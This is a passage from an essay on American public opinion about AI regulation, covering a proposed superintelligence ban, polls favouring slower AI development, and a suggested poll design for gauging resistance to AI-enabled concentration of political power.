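In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to a November article in Reason. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development. It shows that some politicians are paying attention, but it isn't evidence that the public asked for it.

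Polls suggest broad support for milder measures. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. So a permanent ban on superintelligence probably goes further than most people want, although neither poll directly measured support for the bill.

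It is also unclear whether politicians were following the public. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks that AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other dangers made people more anxious, so some public worry may have started with the elite. But the public may also have influenced politicians. Mamo noted that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a response to public resistance, but acknowledged not having seen the governors' private polling. Voters who want action may also struggle to find a party to press for it, since 39 percent of Labow's respondents trusted neither party when asked which would handle AI better.

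General worry about AI is a poor measure of people's readiness to resist AI-enabled power concentration, and could even help bring it about. Someone frightened of rogue agents might welcome a government council with authority over every AI company, which is how power begins to concentrate in the 80,000 Hours story. Pollsters could measure this readiness better by adapting Clayton's experiment on the ballot-counting law. They could describe a step that lays the groundwork for power concentration, such as an order that military AI obey the president personally, without calling it a threat, then ask people what they think of it and whether they would sign a petition against it.
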